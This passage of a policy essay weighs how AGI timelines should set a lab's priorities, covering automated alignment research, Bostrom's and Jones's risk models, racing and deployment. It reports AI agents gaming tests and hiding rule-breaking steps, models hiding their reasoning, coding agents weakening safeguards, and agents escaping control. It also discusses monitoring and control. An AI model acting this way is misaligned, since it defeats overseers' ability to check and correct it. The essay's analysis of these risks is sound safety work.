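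performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

A score of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the student has reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents had about seven times as many hours if the two people worked eight-hour days, but the argument for waiting relies on AI systems' hours being cheap.

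The agents' methods worked less well in other settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding, and the second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some agents also tried to game the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer.

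The second trial was closer to the work that labs do before a release. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten bad habits, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each method got about half an hour of training on a single chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap, for flattery, to 96 percent, for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a goal but not its purpose. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

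Claude's best methods for deception closed 85 percent of the gap on average, against 20 percent for human ideas. This comparison overstates Claude's lead, because the 85 percent is an average of the best results from long series of attempts, while the 20 percent is an average of single proposals from six people. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead for Claude's best method for deception, which was 20 percent better than the best human one. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents could, and they took about six hours on average to beat the best human ideas.

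Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, close to the 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. These percentages cover only the ten measured failures. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

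### Useful before dangerous, and for long enough

A lab can rely on AI labour only if AI becomes good at safety research before it becomes able and inclined to sabotage that research. Today's released models seem to meet this condition, though only narrowly. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work in the second trial. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic does not expect every future model to do this, and staff at the labs have already described unreleased models that hide their reasoning.

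Safety researchers, whether human or AI, also need access to the systems that keep AI in check. In an incident report on October 20, OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can do this kind of damage through carelessness, without a secret goal. The skill that lets a model find flaws in a monitoring system would also help it evade that system.

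*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a lab might hand safety research over to AI agents in stages. People first confirm that one generation of agents is not scheming. Those agents help people gather evidence about the next generation, whose agents then help assess the one after, and so on. As the agents improve, people delegate more of the research to them. The hope is that if each new generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the existing agents can work out how to align it.

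Errors in such a chain add up. If each assessment has a 2 percent chance of clearing a scheming model, and the chances are independent, ten assessments have an 18 percent chance of clearing at least one. That model would then help assess its successors.

The assessments also take time, and AI labour that speeds them up will also speed up work on the next model. METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the interval between generations could be short. If a lab needs four months to assess a model and its next one is ready in two, it must either hold the new model back or use it on incomplete evidence. A plan to advance now and do safety work later therefore requires the lab to slow down later, when its rivals may be moving faster than they are now.

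### Who would get the AI labour?

AI systems need chips to do research, so a lab that left safety research to them would have to give safety a large share of its chips just when those chips had become most valuable for building the next model. OpenAI's Superalignment team was already waiting for chips in 2024, when chips could do much less.

OpenAI has since published a small piece of evidence about how spare chips get used. In the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but similar work on other models grew enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that chips affected by new controls will naturally be used for other research. Nothing in that process would direct them to safety research unless someone had decided on it beforehand.

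More encouragingly, by OpenAI's measure, the working weeks its staff contributed to safety and alignment grew 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the growth to new hires, staff moving into safety and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. This shows that a lab can redirect people fairly quickly, at least after a frightening incident, but not that it would do so on schedule in the middle of a race.

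The lab would also gain little compute by postponing safety research. Safety receives 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, and moving that share to other research would give the other research about 6.4 percent more. If the company's research compute grows as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year, it will grow by that much in about sixteen days. Moving the safety staff as well would help the other research somewhat, but the people who know most about safety would then be busy elsewhere when AI systems became able to do safety research.

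### Checking work that people cannot grade

A computer could score the results of both of Anthropic's trials. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that experts can agree on what counts as success. Other tasks are fuzzy, and on some of these human judgement is both uncertain and wrong in consistent ways. One such task is judging whether a well-behaved model will stay well behaved once it has real power.

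Capability research has a much higher proportion of tasks with easily measured results than safety research does. A capability team can change how it trains a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. A safety team can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to take over, so it has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. For many of these judgements, the only reward developers can use in reinforcement learning is the approval of people who may be mistaken, and training on approval teaches a model to make errors that reviewers miss.

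This is why AI may automate capability research first. Capability research also involves fuzzy judgement, such as choosing which idea deserves an expensive training run, and an AI that learned to choose well might apply the same judgement to safety research. But an unsuccessful training run reveals a bad choice within months, while a mistaken judgement that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model has done something irreversible.

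Human safety research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make it worse. An AI's mistakes may not look like a person's, so reviewers may not know where to look for them, and some of its arguments may be too complex for anyone to follow. AI also produces so much work that reviewers will have to hurry. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have precise standards for finding such mistakes and, increasingly, software that checks proofs, but safety researchers have neither for most of what matters in their field.

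A large number of AI-written studies would give less reassurance than it seemed to. Suppose that copies of the same AI write ten studies of a scheming model, and each study has a 50 percent chance of missing the scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. But the copies share training data and habits of thought. If there is a 10 percent chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption that makes them miss the scheming, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 10 percent, and an eleventh study from the same AI would barely change that.

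AI might also help to solve this problem. The April trial was about weak supervision partly because a method that worked generally could help people train AI on fuzzy tasks. Anthropic also suggests that a very large number of cheap experiments could make up for poor research taste. That might work where a test can identify good results, but more experiments don't help anyone decide whether the test measures the right thing.

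### What people should work on meanwhile

Some human safety work does lose value if AI will be able to do it. A researcher who spends six months adjusting training methods to improve a model's score on an existing deception benchmark is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour and can try more than 150 methods in two days. The same goes for much of the routine coding of experiments and for surveys of published methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

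Other work becomes more valuable because later AI labour depends on it. Somebody has to establish that the first AI systems that do research are not scheming, or contain them well enough that scheming wouldn't matter, before relying on their results. People also need hard-to-game tests for failures that have no benchmark yet. According to the technical report on the April trial, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, evaluation design is the new bottleneck in alignment research.

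Methods for checking fuzzy work are the most urgent, because a lab that lacks them can't tell whether its AI researchers have solved anything. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could start now. In one, AI agents take over a research project from its saved notes and code, and people compare the agents' conclusions with those of the original team. In another, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In a third, non-experts work on a problem that experts can already grade, and researchers measure which methods of AI assistance help them reach the right answer.

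None of this requires a stronger model than the labs already have. They could give agents the crisp part of safety research now and move the people this frees up to the fuzzy part. A lab that builds stronger models first and does neither would have thousands of AI researchers once AI labour is abundant, but no reliable way to tell which of their findings were true.

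## What would be lost by going slower?

Even the safety research that cannot wait for better AI takes people and chips from products or capability research. Opponents of slowing down worry that cures would come too late for many people alive now, and that a careless rival would take the lead. They add that labs would lose the lessons and income that releases bring.

### People who cannot wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring AI risk to wide attention, later made a case for haste. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence under human control might cure most of what kills them, including ageing, so a month's delay could mean around five million more deaths.

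Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

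These limits are so high because the only alternative is never. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose that an immediate launch has a risk p₀ and that safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The wait that gives people now alive the longest average life is

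t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

and if t comes out negative, the best time to launch is now.

If safety research cuts the risk of dying in an AGI launch by 10 percent a year, the best time to wait before launching is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent and 9.4 years when it is 50 percent. In both cases, the wait ends when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of surviving the launch from 81.4 to 83.2 percent, but one person in forty would die during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

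| Risk removed by safety work each year | Best wait, 20% initial risk | Best wait, 50% initial risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if the research works very well. In the table, at an initial risk of 50 percent, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year more than halves the wait and cuts the risk at launch by over four fifths. So even someone who cares only about getting the cures quickly may have a reason to move a lab's staff into safety research, especially those working on products, since moving them need not delay AGI.

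The model overstates the harm of waiting because its death rate is too high. Bostrom derives the rate from an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years, as if people of every age were equally likely to die next year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. At the lower rate, people would wait until the risk fell to about 6 percent, which would lengthen the wait from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be several years.

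A fuller version of the model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. In his example, sixteen months with it would remove nearly half of the risk, while five years of work beforehand would remove less than a quarter. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then delay its release.

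Those rates of progress are guesses. The model also treats all the danger as coming at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested. A lab that pauses with AGI already running on its computers faces some of the risk throughout the pause.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Counting future generations would make delay much easier to justify. If humanity could last another million years, a year's delay would lose a millionth of that future, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by just one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* likewise concludes that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible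 rather than as fast as possible.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, was dismayed by Bostrom's new paper. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that people care about more than how long they live. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström has no survey to support his guess about what people would accept, but the people proposing the gamble should be the ones to find out, because it would put everyone else at risk too.

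### Wealth or longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. Whether the growth is worth the risk depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

In an example from the 2023 working paper, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, and that multiple rises as they get richer. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a risk aversion of 1, they stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and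 a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the threshold drops to five, and they should never start because the multiple is already six.

In Jones's second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

| Risk aversion | AI brings only wealth | AI also halves the death rate |
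|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, extra wealth barely raises the acceptable risk. Even infinite wealth would raise it only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year raises the discounted value of the future by a third. A 25 percent chance of losing everything would cancel that gain, so longer life accounts for most of the 29 percent.

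The economic case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine. A cheaper chatbot or a better coding assistant makes people richer, but by these figures that justifies very little risk. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent even with ten years for safety work and strong international cooperation. A takeover need not kill everyone, so his estimate isn't strictly comparable with these figures. But at a risk aversion of 2, even that scenario, his most favourable, would be too dangerous if AI brought only wealth.

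Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who are not yet born, though he discounts their welfare. As that discount shrinks, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could have the same AI later and more safely, most of those generations would get their longer lives anyway.

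Jones notes that the model leaves out both safety spending and the option of delay. Tom Houlden added safety progress to it in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases. In Bostrom's work, the acceptable risk was 97 percent when the alternative was never building advanced AI, but 18.6 percent when people could wait for safety research that removed a tenth of the risk each year.

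About as many people die during a month of delay whether timelines are short or long, but the delay can achieve more when they are short, so it is often more worthwhile. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause after AGI is built is under four months if AGI is ten years away, about nine months if it is five years away, and sixteen months if it is already here. The pause is longest in the last case because safety research has had less time, which leaves more risk to remove. With an initial risk of 80 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years as the timeline shortens, but at 50 percent it is 1.3 years in all three cases.

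Releasing products more slowly, by contrast, doesn't postpone the cures. Customers go without a better tool for a few months, and on a short timeline they lose less because a stronger model would soon have replaced it anyway. An exception is a tool that medical researchers are using to find treatments now. Bostrom points out that better medicine before AGI would make it reasonable to wait longer for AGI, so there is some case for slowing frontier development while continuing to serve these researchers well.

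### Rivals who might not slow down

One argument against slowing down is that if a careful country or company does so, a careless one will build AGI first. The Trump administration made a version of this argument official policy in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states such as China, although Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

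The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- The country that controls it first will be able to dominate all the others.
- It matters enormously which country that is.
- A rival is already racing, or is likely to.

A country that accepts all four has little reason to tolerate rules that would slow its own companies.

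How much the United States would lose by a delay depends on the size of its lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15 percent. If China's total tripled every year, about as fast as OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing, China would need a year and a half to reach the current American level, even if the United States added nothing in the meantime. This suggests that the United States could pause for weeks or a few months without losing its lead. But its lead in AI is smaller than its lead in computing power, because a follower can train its models on the answers of a leader's models, and catching up takes fewer resources than going first.

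The gaps between companies are much smaller. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead, and any lead is a few months. If an American lab slowed down alone, another would probably overtake it long before a Chinese lab did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the chance of the outcome people fear. A government that expects a rival to gain the power to dominate it has a reason to attack first, perhaps by bombing the rival's data centres. AI might also learn to locate nuclear submarines, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear war. And no country would win the race if the one that finished first lost control of its AI, which might happen.

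A race also leaves less labour for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for research, before the next one replaces it. Companies under pressure will assign more of their people and AI systems to capabilities. Much of the remaining safety research is testing for danger, and the results are of little use to a lab that feels unable to stop.

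A lead in AI may also be worth less than it seems, because a slightly better AI may not be enough to dominate a rival, and spies can steal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. This is an argument for moving some product engineers into security, since a lab whose latest model could be stolen may keep more of its lead by protecting that model than by improving it.

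Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice between racing and restraint as a game between two countries. In the version that favours racing, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, so racing is better whatever the other country does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the benefit of winning is doubtful. With these scores, racing and restraint are equal if the other country holds back, but racing is still better, by 1 to 0, if the other country races. A country therefore never does worse by racing.

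Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They cite 2025 research that found no sign, in China's public statements or its investment, that it was racing for AGI. They also recommend agreements that each side can check and enforce. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

The evidence about China is more than a year old, and governments can change course quickly. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026), a more recent but weaker source by a technology commentator, compares fourteen statements about AI risk. The American ones all put powerful AI within a decade, while the four from China give no dates. Parekh also notes that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the White House that month, so the two governments were at least talking. This evidence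 doesn't prove that China would match American restraint, but it is a poor basis for assuming that China will race regardless.

Most of the loss comes from slowing capability research rather than products. With a shorter timeline, a lab that slows down loses more ground to its American rivals. When the length of task that models could do doubled every seven months, a lab that lost a month gave its rivals a lead of about 10 percent on that measure. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lead is about 21 percent. Against China, a short timeline probably makes the loss smaller, because China has less time to catch up in chips. Taylor and MacAskill assumed that an American lab would be ahead in 2027 but thought that China might lead by 2035. So the nearer AGI is, the less reason China gives American labs to reject a joint slowdown, provided that they can keep their models from being stolen.

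### Faults that only users find

Companies also defend frequent releases, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, as a way to learn. Some faults are too rare to find any other way. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases each day.

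Public use can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The results of the company's tests and of a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because of public complaints. Running the same tests for longer might not have caught the problem.

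Parekh makes the general case from history. Machines surpassed people at flying and ground travel early in the twentieth century, and licences, air traffic control and seat belts followed years later, once people knew what went wrong. But that method depends on people being able to write new rules after an accident, as they could after every crash in that history. It can't work for a failure that permanently removes human control.

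Delaying a release limits what a company learns about some faults more than others. Flattery, rare mistakes and new kinds of fraud show up in ordinary use because they depend on who the users are and how many there are. The escapes at OpenAI happened without any users, so the company would have learned from them even if it had never released those models.

Other faults would appear only in much stronger systems. A scheming model that is too weak to succeed has every reason to behave well with customers. A harmless model would also behave well, so even a billion trouble-free conversations would barely help distinguish the two. Researchers might learn more by searching those conversations for small slips, as Marius Hobbhahn proposed, or by putting the model in situations where it believes it could misbehave without being caught, which they can do without releasing it.

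Slowing capability research takes away less of what people learn from using AI than holding back products does. If the next model arrives later, the public and researchers have more time with the current one. But if a lab delays its releases and keeps training stronger models in private, users and governments get less practice with AI before AGI arrives.

Pausing research can still create risks. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in training, so that progress jumps when training restarts. If Anthropic's stock of chips grew as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year, it would have twice as many chips after a six-month pause. The company could reduce this risk by using the extra chips for safety research and increasing the size of its training runs in steps. Bostrom also warns that if people pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing,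 they may refuse to pause again when it matters.

A short timeline makes the lessons from each release more valuable, because fewer releases remain before AGI. More would therefore be lost by holding back products while research continues. The same isn't true of slowing the research itself, because that adds time between models.

### Revenue for the safety team

Safety researchers need salaries and chips, and frontier labs pay for both with money from customers and investors. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, it could not pay for its safety research for long, and outside grants would not cover the cost. Its researchers would also lose access to the newest models, which most need study.

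Slightly slower products are a much smaller threat. If lower sales forced Anthropic to cut its research compute by a tenth, safety research would have as many chips as before if its share of that compute rose from 6 to 6.7 percent. If the company doubled the share to 12 percent, research compute would have to fall by more than half before safety was worse off. Revenue does pay for safety, but that supports putting more engineers on products only if enough of the extra money goes to safety. OpenAI's broken promise to the Superalignment team is a reason to want a written commitment to fund safety, with someone outside the company to check it.

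Future revenue is also less useful for safety work if AGI is near. Money that a new product earns in 2029 can't pay for research that a lab needs to finish in 2028. A lab with a long timeline could reasonably build the business first and expand its safety team later, but one that expects AGI in two years has much less to gain by waiting for the profits.

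## Should the priority given to safety depend on a forecast at all?

The value of safety work, delay and revenue depends on when AGI arrives, but an executive who distrusts every forecast still has to divide computing chips between safety and products. Some researchers think this can be done without predicting a date. They would have safety methods ready whenever AGI comes, respond to dangers that already exist, or concentrate on how quickly institutions can adapt.

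### Methods a lab could use at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan without assuming a date for the arrival of powerful AI. They are highly uncertain about the timing but find it plausible by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that the company could put in place quickly if necessary. They therefore prefer methods that fit the way developers already train and run models. Other approaches might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

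The plan covers misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to hurt others, and misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. To guard against misuse, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. If it finds any, it protects the model from theft, limits who can use it and watches for attempts to abuse it. The company would try to prevent misalignment in training, partly by using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In case that failed, it would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and close monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines includes the same precaution, which it calls control.

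Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes, such as an AI overloading a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of these. They also leave out structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, so no developer could remove them by fixing its own model. They leave the novel dangers of superintelligence for later work. The most capable system they plan for would match the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

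The plan excludes structural risks such as pressure from competitors, so it doesn't cover the conflict between safety and products. A lab could have every method ready and still decline to use one that made its chatbot slower. A method may also fail in practice. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed when the company needed it.

The plan still relies on forecasts. Preferring methods that suit today's models makes most sense if AGI comes soon and grows out of those models. If it came in 2045 from a different kind of system, the slower theoretical work might prove more useful. The company would also forecast when its models will reach each dangerous ability, so it can prepare in time. But those forecasts are much narrower than a date for AGI, and testers can check them against the next model.

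### Danger without general intelligence

The case for safety work may not depend on a forecast if today's systems are dangerous enough. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to make a biological weapon and needs only a model that is very good at biology. AI has improved unevenly so far, so the first society-wide harm could come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

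Hacking is the clearest current example. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

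The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was serious enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to say organisations must reassess their resilience now.

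A company whose network these models could enter faces the same risk whether or not they are close to AGI. Their abilities justify spending on tests, safeguards and security this year. They are a weaker reason to study takeover by systems far more capable than people, and Transformer accepts that loss of control is one of the risks that depend on AGI. That concedes slightly too much, because the agents that escaped at OpenAI were well short of AGI, and the company lost control of them for a few hours or days. An irreversible loss of control may require AGI.

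Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has suggested that people think about "timelines till things get crazy" instead of the date of AGI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she offers a version that a government could plan around. The first model with a given ability needs a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a model with the same ability may run on a gaming chip in a laptop. If an ability costs $100 million at first and the price falls tenfold a year, it will cost $100,000 after three years, which many criminal groups could afford.

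Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". During it, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, they might train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the new abilities into defensive software and plan how the economy would recover. For biology, they might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers these examples only as a sketch. Delaying open releases or forecasting particular abilities earlier would lengthen the buffer.

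*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to prepare in this way. Controlling which AI systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones.

Toner's proposal replaces one distant date with many nearer ones, each for a single ability whose progress testers can track. That is an improvement, but it works only if the buffers are long enough to use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Toner is pessimistic about what happens if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doubts that adaptation would work as well against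 AI systems that are trying to take control. AGI timelines therefore still matter to her plan, because faster progress toward AGI would shorten every buffer.

### When institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor are better known for arguing that rapid progress in AI will change the world slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. A better method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it, and each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

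Their main precedent is electricity. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity gains were still hard to find, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but a similar cycle of practice and improvement took over two decades for cars because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe.

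Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the large economic effects of AI will take decades, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast. They think most of the danger also comes from deployment, which gives people time to find faults. A business would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had done well on less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also reject multiplying the probability of catastrophe by its severity, because they think nobody has good grounds for estimating the probability.

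The claim about deployment is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had adopted them. AI companies also adopt AI in their own research far faster than a hospital or a bank would. A takeoff would start inside these companies, where the institutional limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to slow adoption are weakest.

They have since narrowed the argument. In a 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on what people do to help the defenders. Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government controls.

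In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they note that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote in their tests. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the speed of AI's effects. They want resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risks, with alignment as one defence among many.

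They use medicine to show how much the limits matter. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask how to make trials faster. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying AGI by a month would cause fewer deaths than Nick Bostrom's calculation implies, and faster trials would save lives whenever AGI arrived.

In these essays, Narayanan and Kapoor would spend mainly on defences outside the labs. They would fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond tech companies' software. They would also pay for better screening of DNA orders, monitoring of AI failures, and research into how attackers actually use AI, since very little is known about this. They would strengthen the free press and protect workers. They favour competition and open models more cautiously, admitting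 that both might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They oppose licences to build or distribute powerful models, bans on open models, and most efforts to remove dangerous knowledge from models or stop other developers from retraining them. All of these depend on keeping powerful AI in few hands, so a leak or a cheaper training method could defeat them, and enforcement would have to become more intrusive as costs fell. They also oppose treating old risks such as bioterrorism as AI risks and putting AI-specific measures first. They accept some milder controls, calling limits on chip exports a modest intervention and saying that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time.

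Much of this agenda is product work. An engineer who builds a tool that finds flaws in a hospital's software serves a customer and makes an attack less harmful, so a lab would not have to choose between the two. But most of the money would have to come from governments, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at coordinating so many agencies and outside groups. Stronger networks would also limit the damage if a lab's models escaped, but they would not stop the lab from building models it couldn't control.

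### Preparing too early and preparing too late

Another argument is that people should prepare for early AGI because forecasts are unreliable. If preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too early, it makes sense to prepare even when early AGI is fairly unlikely. Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against this reasoning, which compares four outcomes.

| | AGI arrives in the early 2030s | AGI arrives around 2050 |
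|---|---|---|
| People prepare in the 2020s | They pay for the preparation and may have safeguards in time | They have neglected present problems and perhaps passed bad rules, but keep useful staff and testing capacity |
| People wait | Dangerous abilities spread without safeguards, regulation is chaotic, and better-prepared countries gain ground | They lose little if they start later |

The argument turns on the difference between waiting when AGI comes early, which could be a catastrophe, and preparing when it comes late, which wastes some money. Preparation is worthwhile when

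p × b > c

where p is the chance of early AGI, b is the harm that preparation would prevent if AGI came early, and c is what the preparation costs after subtracting anything useful it would provide anyway.

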